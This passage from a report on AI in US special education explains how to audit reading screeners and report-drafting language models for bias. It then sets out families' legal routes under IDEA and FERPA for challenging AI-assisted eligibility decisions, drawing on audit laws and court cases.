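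*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with an invented medical task, in which warning people about AI errors made them less likely to take on the AI's bias. But the participants had no expertise to rely on, and 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan, so a general reminder to "check the output" probably does little for a psychologist. A specific warning might help more, such as a note that the software often suggests emotional disturbance when the file contains many discipline reports.

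Explaining an AI's advice may not help reviewers catch its bias. *From model failure to system harm* reports that when researchers gave 457 clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI, the clinicians' accuracy dropped by 11.3 points, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not significantly protect them. The article also describes withholding some of an AI's recommendations to reduce automation bias. It says that, besides being present, a reviewer needs enough knowledge, room to think, the authority to overrule the software and a real opportunity to do so.

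One member of an eligibility team could read the original scores, teachers' notes and parents' account without seeing the AI draft, then speak first at the meeting. This takes that person a few hours per child. A district could do this only in cases where judgement matters most and the data are vaguest, such as a suspected emotional disturbance, and still save time on the rest.

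## How can such a tool be audited?

A psychologist sees one child at a time, but a tool's bias usually shows only across hundreds of children. To audit a tool for bias, someone has to check its results for many children against independent evidence about the same children. A state or a group of districts could audit a reading screener with the steps below. Software that drafts reports needs a different kind of audit because it produces prose instead of a score.

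### Stating the use and the harm

Auditors should first write down what the school will do with a flag and how each kind of error would harm a child. For a screener whose flags lead only to extra reading practice, sensitivity matters most.

The passing mark should be set before anyone sees the results, for example a sensitivity of at least 80% in every group. Otherwise, a district that has already paid for a tool will be tempted to accept whatever figure it gets.

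The audit also has to match the conditions of real use, including the time of year, because an audit in May would be a poor guide to how a tool works in October. The technical manual for Multitudes, another reading screener, recommends that schools wait until kindergartners have had at least eight weeks of teaching before testing them.

### Deciding who really has a disability

An audit should compare the tool's results with new evaluations by trained assessors who don't know the tool's score or any earlier decision. Schools' past eligibility decisions are a bad reference standard, because a tool that copied the schools' mistakes would appear perfectly accurate. The assessors should test bilingual children in both languages and ask what teaching each child has had. They can still see a child's race and hear an accent, so keeping the scores from them removes only some of the possible bias.

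Two assessors should also evaluate some of the same children separately. If they disagree about 15 of every 100 children and the tool appears to have an error rate of 10%, most of those apparent errors may be the assessors' mistakes.

A later reading test is a cheaper reference standard because schools already give such tests. The National Center on Improving Literacy's *Core Considerations for Selecting a Literacy Screener* (2022), a federally funded brief, defines sensitivity as the ability to identify children who will fall short on a later assessment. The results of these tests don't depend on past eligibility decisions, but they don't show why a child reads poorly.

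Good teaching can also make the screener look worse. Suppose a screener correctly flags 80 of 100 children who would otherwise fail the later test, and extra help enables 30 of those 80 to pass. Only 70 children now fail, and the screener flagged 50 of them, so its measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 71%.

### How many children the audit needs

Sensitivity concerns only children who have the condition, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many of them the auditors find. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual formula is

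number of children with the condition = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) ÷ d²

If a tool's expected sensitivity is 80%, auditors need about 246 eligible children to estimate it with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. They don't know in advance which children are eligible, so at a base rate of 10% they would have to evaluate about 2,460 children to find them.

If English learners make up 15% of pupils, a separate figure for them would require a school system with about 16,400 pupils in the grade. The auditors could use enrolment records to pick out the English learners, so they would still evaluate only 2,460 pupils.

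| Children with the condition in the group | Margin of error | Children to evaluate (base rate 10%) | Pupils in the grade (group is 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 250 | 1,700 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 500 | 3,300 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 1,000 | 6,700 |
| 246 | ±5 points | 2,460 | 16,400 |

To have a good chance of distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% in one group from 70% in another, auditors need about 290 children with the condition in each group.

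Studies can be far smaller than this. Rhinehart and Gotlieb, in *English Learners' Performance on a Measure of Dyslexia Risk*, tested 54 first-graders and found that English learners performed much like their classmates on many measures. This is useful evidence about average scores, but the sample is too small to estimate a screener's sensitivity precisely. At a base rate of 10%, only about five of the 54 would have dyslexia, and if a screener caught four of those five, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

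### The children nobody flags

Evaluations are expensive, so a district may decide to evaluate only the flagged children. In the earlier example of 1,000 children, the screener flagged 215, of whom 80 had a reading disability, and missed 20 among the 785 it left unflagged. A district that evaluated only the 215 would find just those 80 and could report a sensitivity of 100%, although the true figure is 80%. If teachers referred five of the missed children for evaluation, the reported figure would be 94%.

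The remedy is to evaluate a random sample of the unflagged children. Checking 100 of the 785 would find two or three of the missed children on average. To estimate the total missed, auditors would multiply the number they found by 7.85 (785 divided by 100). Finding two would suggest about 16 in all and a sensitivity of 84%, and finding three would suggest about 24 and a sensitivity of 77%.

With numbers this small, chance strongly affects the result. About one such check in 16 would find no missed children, and about one in ten would find five or more, suggesting a sensitivity of 67% or less. A check of 100 will usually disprove a claim of 100% sensitivity, but it can't measure sensitivity precisely.

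The auditors can estimate the number of missed children more precisely with the same 100 evaluations by concentrating on children who were nearly flagged. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed children are among the 135 unflagged children closest to the cut score. If the auditors evaluate 50 of those 135 and 50 of the other 650, they will find about six missed children on average. Each child evaluated in the first group represents 2.7 children, and each in the second represents 13. This shrinks the margin of error on the number missed by only about a fifth, because each missed child found in the second group adds 13 to the estimate.

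The same approach reduces the cost of a large audit. The screener would flag about 530 of the 2,460 English learners in the earlier example. Evaluating all of those and a random 500 of the rest takes about 1,030 evaluations and gives a margin of about 9 points instead of 5. At the $1,000 that Texas pays for an initial evaluation, the cost falls from about $2.5 million to about $1 million. It might be lower still if assessors gave only reading and language tests.

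Parents would have to consent to these evaluations, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the auditors should report how many refused in each group. If the auditors find a child who was missed, Child Find obliges the district to follow up.

### Reporting results and checking the cut score

The auditors should publish sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value for each group, with the number of children and the confidence interval for each figure. The district then has to choose which measure matters most, because the three can't all be equal across groups when base rates differ.

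A tool may be biased even if an audit finds no statistically significant difference between groups. Suppose the screener finds 82% of 246 disabled children who are native English speakers, with an interval of 77% to 87%, and 70% of 55 disabled English learners, with an interval of 58% to 82%. The difference just misses the usual test of statistical significance, so a vendor might say that the audit found no bias. But the tool may be missing 12 more of every 100 disabled English learners than of every 100 disabled native speakers, and the district should evaluate more English learners to find out.

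The auditors should also recalculate the results at several cut scores using data from local children, since the vendor chose its cut score using other children's data. Many screeners sort children into three risk levels. The National Center on Improving Literacy says that low risk typically means a better than 80% chance of meeting expectations on a later assessment, moderate risk a 50% chance, and high risk a less than 20% chance. A district can check these levels a year later at little expense. If half of the English learners rated high-risk pass the later test but only 15% of other high-risk children do, the rating is probably too harsh on English learners, unless they received much better help than the others.

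### Repeating the audit after an update

A software update can invalidate a good audit result. Repeating the whole audit after every update would be impractical, but a district could, with parents' permission, keep a few hundred recordings that human scorers have already marked. It would run them through each new version and count how many children in each group move from one side of the cut score to the other. If many do, the district needs new evaluations to tell whether the change is an improvement.

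The vendor must not train on the recordings used for the audit, or the software may do better on them than on recordings of new children. Keeping these recordings is difficult because several New Mexico districts have promised parents that they will delete recordings. Using recordings from volunteers, stored separately, would avoid most of this problem.

### Auditing software that drafts reports

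A language model that writes evaluation reports can get a single sentence wrong, leave out something important or reach the wrong conclusion. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) write in *Whose Knowledge Counts?* that algorithm audits often involve feeding in the same input repeatedly and analysing the outputs. The inputs for auditing a report-writing model should be whole files, with test scores, teachers' notes and parents' accounts. Specialists should first agree on a sound conclusion for each file, and some files should describe children who don't qualify for special education.

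The auditors would then make a second version of each file with one detail changed, such as race or home language. With 40 files, two versions of each and ten runs per version, the software writes 800 drafts. Someone should remove the changed detail from the drafts before other people record the suggested category, the recommended services and any mention of excluded causes such as missed teaching. The ten drafts of each version will resemble one another, so 400 drafts provide less evidence than files from 400 children would, and the auditors should compare the two versions file by file. They should also report how often the software's conclusion changed between runs on the same version of a file.

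Next, a reader checks each statement against the file and marks whether the file supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Even if each of a draft's 60 statements has only a 2% chance of being wrong, about 70% of such drafts will contain at least one error. The specialists should also list beforehand the facts that any fair summary must include, so that readers can count omissions. A draft can pass both checks and still reach the wrong conclusion, so the auditors have to compare its conclusions with the specialists' separately.

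Teachers and parents should help write the files. Zhao's team held four workshops in which 22 public school educators in Hawai'i designed tools for checking what AI produces about Hawaiian culture. The researchers point out that users often notice problems that expert auditors miss, but that teachers seldom have the time, tools or training to check AI output. Someone from a child's community is more likely to know which phrases in a quoted remark would let a model infer the child's background.

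Finally, some psychologists should write reports from these files with the software and others without it, because an audit of the drafts alone can't show what happens after a psychologist edits them.

### What reviewers check now

Existing reviews of reading screeners mostly examine what vendors submit. The best-known national scheme comes from the federally funded National Center on Intensive Intervention. According to its *Tool Chart Users Guide* (2019), developers who choose to take part send in their data, and a committee of experts rates the evidence on classification accuracy, reliability and validity as convincing, partially convincing or unconvincing. The chart also shows how representative the sample was and whether anyone did a bias analysis.

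The chart gives districts more information than most could find alone, and users can click through to the underlying data. But its note about bias shows only that an analysis exists, not that the results were good. The center says that inclusion on the chart is not an endorsement, and it advises schools to ask the vendor when the chart has no data on a subgroup that matters to them.

Test developers and reviewers can also use the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations last revised in 2014, before there were language models that draft reports. The standards treat fairness as a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability. Under them, developers should support each use they recommend with evidence. The standards are professional guidance, so vendors don't have to comply unless a state adopts them or writes its own rules.

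Several states run their own reviews. The Oklahoma State Department of Education's *Mandatory Requirements* set minimums for screeners of 70% sensitivity, 80% specificity, 0.80 on two kinds of reliability and 0.70 on three kinds of validity. A screener that just met the sensitivity and specificity minimums would miss 30 of the 100 disabled children in the earlier example and wrongly flag 180 other children. A minimum for all pupils together can also hide a large gap between groups. If a tool found 74% of disabled children among 85% of the pupils and only 47% among the other 15%, its overall sensitivity would still be 70%, assuming equal base rates.

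Oklahoma's 2025 review, described in the department's *Report on Assessment Review*, required assessments to pass 17 criteria and scored them on 13 optional ones. Amira Learning reports that Amira passed all 17 and got 266 points on the full rubric, against 202 for DIBELS. The department's guide for districts, *Amira Technical Support* (2025), warns that it relies on information from the vendor.

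Amira Learning reports that its screener came first in Georgia's November 2024 review, with 142.6 of 155 points, and that the state then made it the only screener it provides free to every district. The screener earned 19.6 of 20 points for technical adequacy. If those 20 points are part of the 155, technical adequacy counted for about an eighth of the total. The Buros Center for Testing's *Psychometric Review of Reading Screeners for the Nebraska Reading Improvement Act (NRIA)* (2026) covers 11 screeners from seven vendors. A team of experts spent four months on the review, working from documents the vendors supplied.

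In December 2024, California approved four reading screeners for kindergarten to second grade. The HEDCO Institute at the University of Oregon, whose faculty develop a competing screener, DIBELS, says California was the first state to formally recognise the need to distinguish limited English from reading difficulty. Massachusetts's education department (DESE, 2025) recommends screening English learners in both their home language and English where suitable tools exist, and was preparing to approve screeners in other languages for 2026–27.

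These reviews screen out products with little evidence behind them, and they save each district from repeating the work. But experts reading a vendor's documents can't find an error the vendor never looked for. Someone would have to evaluate children independently to find it.

### Proposals for school AI

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* proposes that states require such independent evaluation. It classes tools that affect special education eligibility as high-risk. Before using one, a district would publish an assessment covering the tool's error rates, its results for different groups and how families can appeal. Each year, the district would then report false positives and negatives, flag rates by race, disability and English learner status, and how often staff overrode the tool. Permission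 to use the tool would expire after three years unless the evidence justified renewal.

A yearly count of false negatives is the most valuable item on that list and the hardest to produce, because the district would have to evaluate children the tool did not flag. The memo doesn't explain how districts should do this.

Evidence on AI for pupils with learning disabilities is generally thin. The Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 11 AI interventions that rated none at low risk of bias. Bias here means weak study design, such as the lack of randomized trials, not unfairness between groups. A February 2026 report to the education secretary recommended that a federal research center study how best to evaluate AI tools, according to the National Center for Learning Disabilities' *February 2026 Policy News Round-Up*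 (2026).

### What New York's audit law achieved

New York City offers the best evidence on what happens when a law requires audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. Regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

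*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's law on automated hiring tools and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A school district under a similar law could avoid audits by saying that its psychologists always make the final judgement.

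The audits that did appear were often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 they could find. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Some auditors used randomly generated scores instead of real ones. Others pooled data from several employers, so an employer could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a tool had changed from one year to the next.

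Missing data could have changed the results. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could fall if everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's December 2025 audit. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

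The law did produce more than a hundred public audits where none had existed, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. So an audit can reveal a warning sign even under lax rules. But like the risk ratio in special education, this ratio doesn't measure whether the selections were right.

A state that wants useful audits of school tools should decide for itself which tools are covered, require a reference standard and version numbers, and collect the results in one place. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend central collection and version numbers, along with real penalties for missing audits.

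### Can a small district do any of this?

A district with 200 first-graders is too small to run this audit. If 10% of them have a reading disability, it would see about 20 such children a year and need more than 12 years to find 246. Finding 246 in a group that makes up 15% of its pupils would take 82 years, and the vendor would replace the software many times in that period.

This is a good reason to move the audit to the state, which often chooses or approves the tools anyway. Amira Learning's latest New Mexico figures cover about 59,000 pupils in six grades, or roughly 10,000 in each. A group making up 15% of a grade would have about 1,500 children, including about 150 with the condition. If assessors evaluated all 1,500, the margin of error would be about 6 points. Smaller groups would need several years of data or several states. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to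 train district staff and to work with public universities on independent testing. States could also require vendors to pay for an evaluation they don't control before approving a tool.

A small district can still ask the vendor for the tool's sensitivity and specificity among children like its own, and treat a missing figure as a reason to choose another product. If the contract gives the district access to the recordings, a teacher can mark 50 of them without seeing the software's scores. The district can also keep a list of unflagged children who later turn out to have a disability, and send it to the state.

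A district should be careful about drawing conclusions from a small check. If it evaluates 30 unflagged children and finds no disability, as many as one in ten of its unflagged children could still have one. An unaudited screener is tolerable if a flag leads only to extra reading practice and teachers continue to refer children it doesn't flag. Letting unaudited software suggest a disability category is much harder to justify, because a wrong suggestion can end up in a child's record.

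## How can a family challenge a decision that AI helped to make?

Parents can't audit an AI tool, but they have their child's file and the procedural rights in IDEA, most of which are older than the software. These rights do much more to protect a child whom a school has wrongly labelled than one it has overlooked.

Caleb is nine and has dyslexia, and he acts up when a teacher asks him to read aloud. His psychologist used AI report-writing software that suggested emotional disturbance, probably because his file was full of discipline reports, and the eligibility team adopted the label. Rosa is six, speaks Spanish at home, and also has dyslexia. A screening tool that scores speech rated her risk as low, and nobody has looked further.

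### Consent

Caleb's parents had to consent before the evaluation began. Under the federal definition of consent, the school must tell them everything relevant to the evaluation, and the form must list any records the school will release and to whom. That could cover software, since a psychologist who uploads test scores to a company is releasing records. But privacy law lets a school share records without consent with a contractor under its control, so a district with a proper contract could argue that it didn't have to tell the parents about the company. It would have a harder time defending a psychologist who pasted the scores into her own chatbot account.

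Consent forms tend to describe areas of testing. The plan that one California mother signed in September 2025 listed five areas, such as academic achievement and motor development, and the kind of specialist who would assess each. In *Petaluma City Schools v. Parents on Behalf of Student* (2026), a judge at the California Office of Administrative Hearings found that the plan met all legal requirements. Parents who want to know about software should therefore ask in writing before they sign. The school may not have a ready answer, because many districts still lacked AI policies in late 2025, according to *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025). Tech & Learning's *The Ups and Downs of AI in Special Education* advises schools to list approved AI programs in student handbooks, which would at least show parents what to ask about.

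Rosa's parents signed nothing, since a school doesn't need consent to screen a whole grade.

### Must the notice name the tool?

Before a school labels a child or refuses to evaluate one, it must give the parents prior written notice, which explains the decision in language they can understand. Under eCFR's *Procedural Safeguards*, the notice must include the school's reasons, the other options the team considered and why it rejected them. It must also describe "each evaluation procedure, assessment, record, or report" that the school used as a basis for its action.

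If software scored one of Caleb's tests and the team relied on the score, the notice has to describe that test. The rule doesn't expressly require the product's name, but the parents need to know who or what scored the test in order to question the result.

The report-writing software is a harder case because the district could say that the team relied on the psychologist's report and that the software only helped her write it. Caleb's parents could answer that proposing a category is an evaluation procedure, even if the psychologist signs the report. Their argument is stronger if the category first appeared in the software's draft than if the psychologist had already written it in her notes. No court seems to have decided this question, so for now the notice's list of rejected options may be more useful to the parents. If the notice gives no reason for rejecting a learning disability, that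 suggests nobody considered one.

### Scores, prompts, drafts and recordings

Parents may inspect any education record about their child that the school collects, maintains or uses. eCFR's *Confidentiality of Information* gives a school at most 45 days to provide access, and less if an IEP meeting or a hearing comes sooner. The school may charge for copies but not for searching. It must also answer reasonable requests to explain a record and, if parents ask, give them a list of the types of records it keeps and their locations.

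IDEA takes its definition of an education record from the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the general student privacy law, as the law firm Walsh Gallegos (2023) notes in its training slides. The definition, which was not written with chatbots in mind, broadly covers records that relate directly to a student and that the school or someone acting for it maintains.

| Item | Can Caleb's or Rosa's parents see it? | Reason |
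|---|---|---|
| Scores and risk ratings | Yes | They concern the child, and the school keeps them |
| Recording of the child reading | Yes, while it exists | A company that stores it for the school is acting for the school |
| Drafts of the report | Sometimes | A draft saved in the child's file counts, but one that the psychologist overwrote no longer exists |
| Prompts and the software's replies | Unclear | They concern the child, but the school may not "maintain" them |
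| The program's code and training data | No | They do not relate directly to the child |

A district could argue that a chat log is an education record only if the school placed it in the pupil's file. A federal court in California held this about emails, which resemble prompts, in *S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education* (2009). FERPA also excludes notes that one person keeps as a memory aid and shows to nobody else, though a prompt sent to a company's server doesn't fit that description well.

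A more practical obstacle is that schools can delete recordings. A school may not destroy a record while a parent's request to see it is pending, but it can do so before the parent asks. If Rosa's district deletes recordings daily, her parents will never hear the reading that the software scored. Parents who suspect a problem should therefore ask for the recordings first.

The parents can also ask the school to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading, and can have a hearing if it refuses. This is useful for correcting a factual error, for example if the software had attributed another boy's suspension to Caleb. It is a poor way to challenge the label, because schools treat the label as a professional judgement. If the parents lose the hearing, they can add a statement of disagreement, which the school must keep with the contested record and include whenever it discloses that record.

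### Can a vendor plead trade secrecy?

A vendor can often protect its code, but neither FERPA nor IDEA has a trade-secret exception for a child's own results. The school also has a duty to explain records. If Rosa's mother asks why the software rated her daughter low-risk, repeating the rating doesn't explain it. The vendor can explain a rating without publishing its code by giving the words the software counted as errors, the cut score and the software version.

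A related dispute involved printed tests. California law gives parents the right to copies of their child's test protocols, the forms that hold the questions and the child's answers. A school district objected that copying them would violate the publishers' copyright. In 2005 a federal judge held that the copying was fair use, according to vLex's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*. Wrightslaw, a special education law site, notes that the judge had invited the publishers of the Wechsler and Woodcock-Johnson tests to join the case. Publishers' warnings about copying did not defeat the parents' right, but the ruling concerned a California statute and copyright, so it doesn't settle what happens when a company claims a trade secret.

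### A second opinion that the district pays for

Caleb's parents can answer the report with an independent educational evaluation by a qualified examiner whom the district doesn't employ. If they disagree with the district's evaluation, they can request an independent one at public expense. The district must then, "without unnecessary delay", either pay for it or ask for a hearing to defend its own evaluation. The district may ask why the parents object but can't make them explain. They get one publicly paid evaluation for each district evaluation they dispute. The team must consider the results but doesn't have to adopt them.

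The independent examiner can check much of the software's work without seeing its code. She can test Caleb's reading herself and compare every statement in the report with the scores in his file. If she can get the recordings, she can score them herself by listening. With the parents' permission, she could also remove the names from the file and run it through the same product ten times to see whether the category changes, then see whether removing the discipline reports changes it. She can't estimate how often the software is wrong for children like Caleb, or reproduce a version that the company has since replaced.

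Parents who get an independent evaluation should ask what software the evaluator uses. The evaluator must be independent of the district, but is free to use the same report-writing software that suggested the emotional disturbance classification.

A district that doesn't want to pay for an independent evaluation can ask for a hearing and win. In the Petaluma case, a mother asked for independent evaluations of her seven-year-old daughter on January 10, 2026. The district called the request premature, tried to settle her concerns in meetings, and asked for a hearing 51 days later, a delay the judge found reasonable. The mother had no lawyer and read a 21-page statement. She distrusted the raw data after having trouble getting the test protocols, objected to the psychologist's use of the discrepancy method, and thought her daughter hid her autism at school. The judge ruled for the district in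 May, noting that the mother wasn't trained to give such opinions and had called no expert.

The hearing did not involve AI, but it indicates what a family contesting software would face. The judge gave great weight to assessors who had met the girl, explained their results clearly and testified that they had followed the publishers' instructions. She also recorded that the speech and occupational therapists had written their own findings. A psychologist who had kept a program's interpretation would find it harder to answer questions on these points, especially if the publisher's instructions said that the program was not for diagnosis.

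### Why Rosa is worse off

Rosa's parents have received no notice, and the school did not have to send any. A school must notify parents when it proposes or refuses to do something about their child, and a low-risk rating doesn't count as either. In a state such as New Mexico, where schools must tell parents if their child is flagged, hearing nothing will seem like good news.

Rosa's parents can change this by asking for an evaluation, preferably in writing. The school must then give them a description of their rights and either ask for their consent to evaluate her or send a notice explaining its refusal. Federal rules don't set a specific number of days for the answer, but California requires a proposed assessment plan within 15 days of a referral. If the school refuses because of the screener, the notice has to describe the screener, which may be how her parents first learn of it.

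If the school agrees to evaluate Rosa, she gets the same rights as Caleb. If it refuses, she still can't get an independent evaluation at public expense, because that right depends on disagreeing with an evaluation the district has done. A screener that a teacher uses to plan lessons doesn't count as an evaluation. Her parents can pay for a private evaluation, which the school must consider if it meets the district's criteria, or they can challenge the refusal at a hearing.

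Winning a hearing may not produce an independent evaluation either. In April 2026 a federal court in Virginia overturned a hearing officer's order for an independent evaluation of a kindergartner. The officer had ordered it as a remedy because the district had broken IDEA's discipline rules. Her parents had not made her available for the district to finish its own evaluation, and the court ruled that the district had a right to do the evaluation itself, the law professor Perry Zirkel reported in the *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026) of NASET, an association of special education teachers.

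The low-risk rating can also count against Rosa at the hearing. Hearing officers usually ask whether the school had reason to suspect a disability, and a district can cite the rating as its reason for not suspecting one. Her parents would need other evidence, such as a teacher's emails about her reading or her results on the next year's test. Proof that the screener misses many Spanish-speaking children would help, but it would not show that the screener missed Rosa.

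The filing deadline is also a problem for Rosa. Parents generally have two years to file from when they knew or should have known of the problem. The limit doesn't apply if the district withheld information it was required to provide. Caleb's parents could use that exception if the notice left out a score the team had relied on. Rosa's parents probably could not, because the school wasn't required to tell them about the screener. They would have to argue that they couldn't reasonably have known earlier, and the district would point to her report cards as evidence that they should have.

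### Mediation and state complaints

Both families can try mediation, which is voluntary and state-funded. A signed agreement binds both sides. Caleb's district might agree to a new evaluation by a psychologist who doesn't use the report writer, which would save his parents months. But mediation discussions are confidential, so other families whose children's reports came from the same software would not find out.

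A family can ask the state education department to investigate by filing a state complaint. Anyone, not just a parent, can file one for free within a year of the alleged violation, and the state normally has 60 days to decide. This is probably the best route for a fault in the tool itself. A parents' group could allege that a district used a screener score for a purpose that no validity evidence supported, or that it refused to evaluate children whom the software hadn't flagged. The state can order changes for every affected child. However, some states choose the screener, and they would in effect be investigating their own decision.

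### The hearing and the burden of proof

A due process hearing resembles a small trial before an impartial officer. Both sides may bring lawyers, question witnesses and compel them to attend, and each must disclose its evidence at least five business days before the hearing.

In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the party requesting a special education hearing must prove its case. The parents of a Maryland boy had challenged his IEP, and the first judge had found the evidence so close that the burden of proof decided the outcome. Under the ruling, a family that requests a hearing loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, but states such as New York and New Jersey have since put the burden on school districts by statute.

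The burden of proof affects which route Caleb's parents should choose. If they request a hearing over the label, they must prove that it is wrong, but if they request an independent evaluation and the district files to defend its own, the district must prove that its evaluation was sound. Putting the burden on the district helped the absent family in the San Diego case, where the district could not show that the team had properly decided eligibility. It did not help the Petaluma mother, because the judge believed the district's assessors and she had no expert to contradict them.

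Justice O'Connor reasoned in *Schaffer* that parents can bear the burden of proof because the law gives them access to the school's records and to an outside expert with "the firepower to match the opposition". Software weakens both protections. The records may not include the prompt or the AI's draft, and the outside expert may know reading tests well but not how to test a language model. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the school should bear the burden because it has better access to the evidence. Her argument seems stronger when a company holds some of that evidence.

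Cost makes a challenge harder, because a family that hires an expert to examine the software will normally have to pay the expert even if the family wins. A court may order the district to pay the legal fees of parents who win, but the Supreme Court held in *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006) that this doesn't include fees for expert witnesses.

| Route | Time limits | Who pays | Who must prove the case |
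|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | District must pay or file without unnecessary delay | District, unless it wins a hearing | District |
| Mediation | None fixed | State | Nobody |
| State complaint | File within one year, decision in 60 days | Free to file | The state investigates |
| Due process hearing | File within two years, decision about 75 days later | Each side's own lawyers and experts, though parents who win may recover legal fees | Whoever filed, in most states |
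| Court | File within 90 days of the hearing decision | As for the hearing | Usually whoever lost the hearing |

The 75 days include 30 days to try to settle and 45 days for the hearing and decision, and hearing officers can extend them. Some states set different limits for filing.

The school's failure to mention its software won't win the case by itself. When the question is whether a child received an appropriate education, a procedural error counts only if it impeded the child's right to that education, significantly impeded the parents' part in the decision, or deprived the child of some educational benefit. Caleb's parents could argue that they couldn't take a proper part in the meeting about his category because nobody told them where the category came from. IDEA also doesn't require schools to choose the correct category as long as an eligible child gets suitable help, so some courts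 have treated a wrong label as harmless. His parents should therefore stress the label's effects, for example that he got a behavior plan and no reading instruction.

During the dispute, a child generally stays in their current placement. This protects Caleb, who remains in his ordinary class, but leaves Rosa in hers without help.

There appears to be no published hearing or court decision on an AI-assisted evaluation, though one could exist, since hearing decisions are scattered across state websites. Hearing officers may also have ruled on evaluations without anyone at the hearing knowing that software helped write them.

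### What judges required in Idaho and Houston

The two cases most similar to such a challenge come from outside special education. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after a formula cut the Medicaid budgets that paid for their care. The state called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it until the court ordered it to. The plaintiffs' experts could then show that the state had thrown out most of its records as incomplete or unbelievable and built the formula on the rest. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting the plaintiffs from cuts that the state's notices had not properly explained. In 2016 Judge Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to fix the formula and test it regularly. He also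 found that the appeals process did not solve the problem, since many participants could not use it without help, and ordered the state to ensure that they had suitable representatives.

The other case concerned teachers in Houston, whose school district rated them partly by value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher raised pupils' test results beyond what their past results predicted. SAS, the company that calculated the scores, kept its program secret, and even the district could not check the scores. In 2017 Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that firing people over such scores denied them due process, because teachers had no meaningful way to find an error. He rejected their other constitutional claims. He also wrote that if due process and trade secrecy conflict, the district should drop the policy rather than make the company reveal its secrets. The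 case settled that year before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

For Caleb, the Houston reasoning is the more useful of the two because it doesn't depend on forcing a vendor to open its code. A district that cannot let parents check a score can stop relying on it. Under the Idaho case, giving each person an appeal doesn't excuse an unreliable tool. Both ideas fit IDEA's existing requirement that assessments be valid for their purpose.

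Both cases differ seriously from special education decisions, though. Idaho's formula set the budget, and Houston planned to dismiss teachers over their scores, whereas a school team can reject a suggested category. A district would argue that the team's judgement makes the software's reliability much less important. Families may also have trouble raising the constitutional argument. In *Wilkes v. Canyons School District* (2026), a federal judge in Utah dismissed a family's due process claim because it rested on rights that IDEA and other statutes already provide. The Idaho and Houston cases also do little for Rosa, because those plaintiffs had lost money or faced losing their jobs, while a child whom a screener misses has nothing for the school to take away.

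### Families use AI too

According to Zirkel, *Wilkes* brought AI into special education litigation. The parents' side used it. A boy with autism in Utah lost his IEP just before middle school in 2023, over his parents' objections. He began failing classes and refusing to go to school. The district declined to re-evaluate him that December, agreed in March after the parents hired a lawyer, and found him eligible again in May 2024. The parents requested a hearing that October, seeking a remedy for failures going back to third grade. The hearing officer ruled against them in March 2025, and they went to federal court.

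The parents' 91-page complaint cited nonexistent court decisions to get around the two-year limit. The district pointed this out, but the parents' response on that issue didn't address it. Their legal team called another false citation a "scrivener's error" and said that the team was made up of two solo practitioners, an intern and a new paralegal, and couldn't afford the research databases that large firms use. Their lawyer had already been admonished about AI in another order. In May 2026 the court limited the IDEA claim to the two-year period and ordered the lawyer to pay the district $7,000 toward its legal costs, NASET reports. By then, 19 months after the parents first asked for a hearing, the court had still not reviewed the hearing officer's main ruling.

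The lost argument may have had little chance anyway. But the judge wrote that even one invented citation undermines the credibility of the whole document, so such citations can hurt a child with a real grievance.

Parents without lawyers are probably making similar mistakes. According to K-12 Dive, state agencies told the federally funded Center for Appropriate Dispute Resolution in Special Education (CADRE) that they now receive complaints with hundreds of pages attached and hearing requests citing invented cases. Some parents have left their AI prompts in the documents. In a survey of 35 states, written state complaints rose 56% between the 2023–24 and 2025–26 school years, while due process complaints rose 7%. Chatbots could explain this pattern if they made it easier to write the kind of complaint that doesn't need a lawyer, but there are other possible explanations. Callie Oettinger,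 a parent who tracks these cases, points to help that children missed during the pandemic. The groups that ran the survey say many families doubt that the federal civil rights office, which has closed seven of its 12 regional offices, can handle their complaints.

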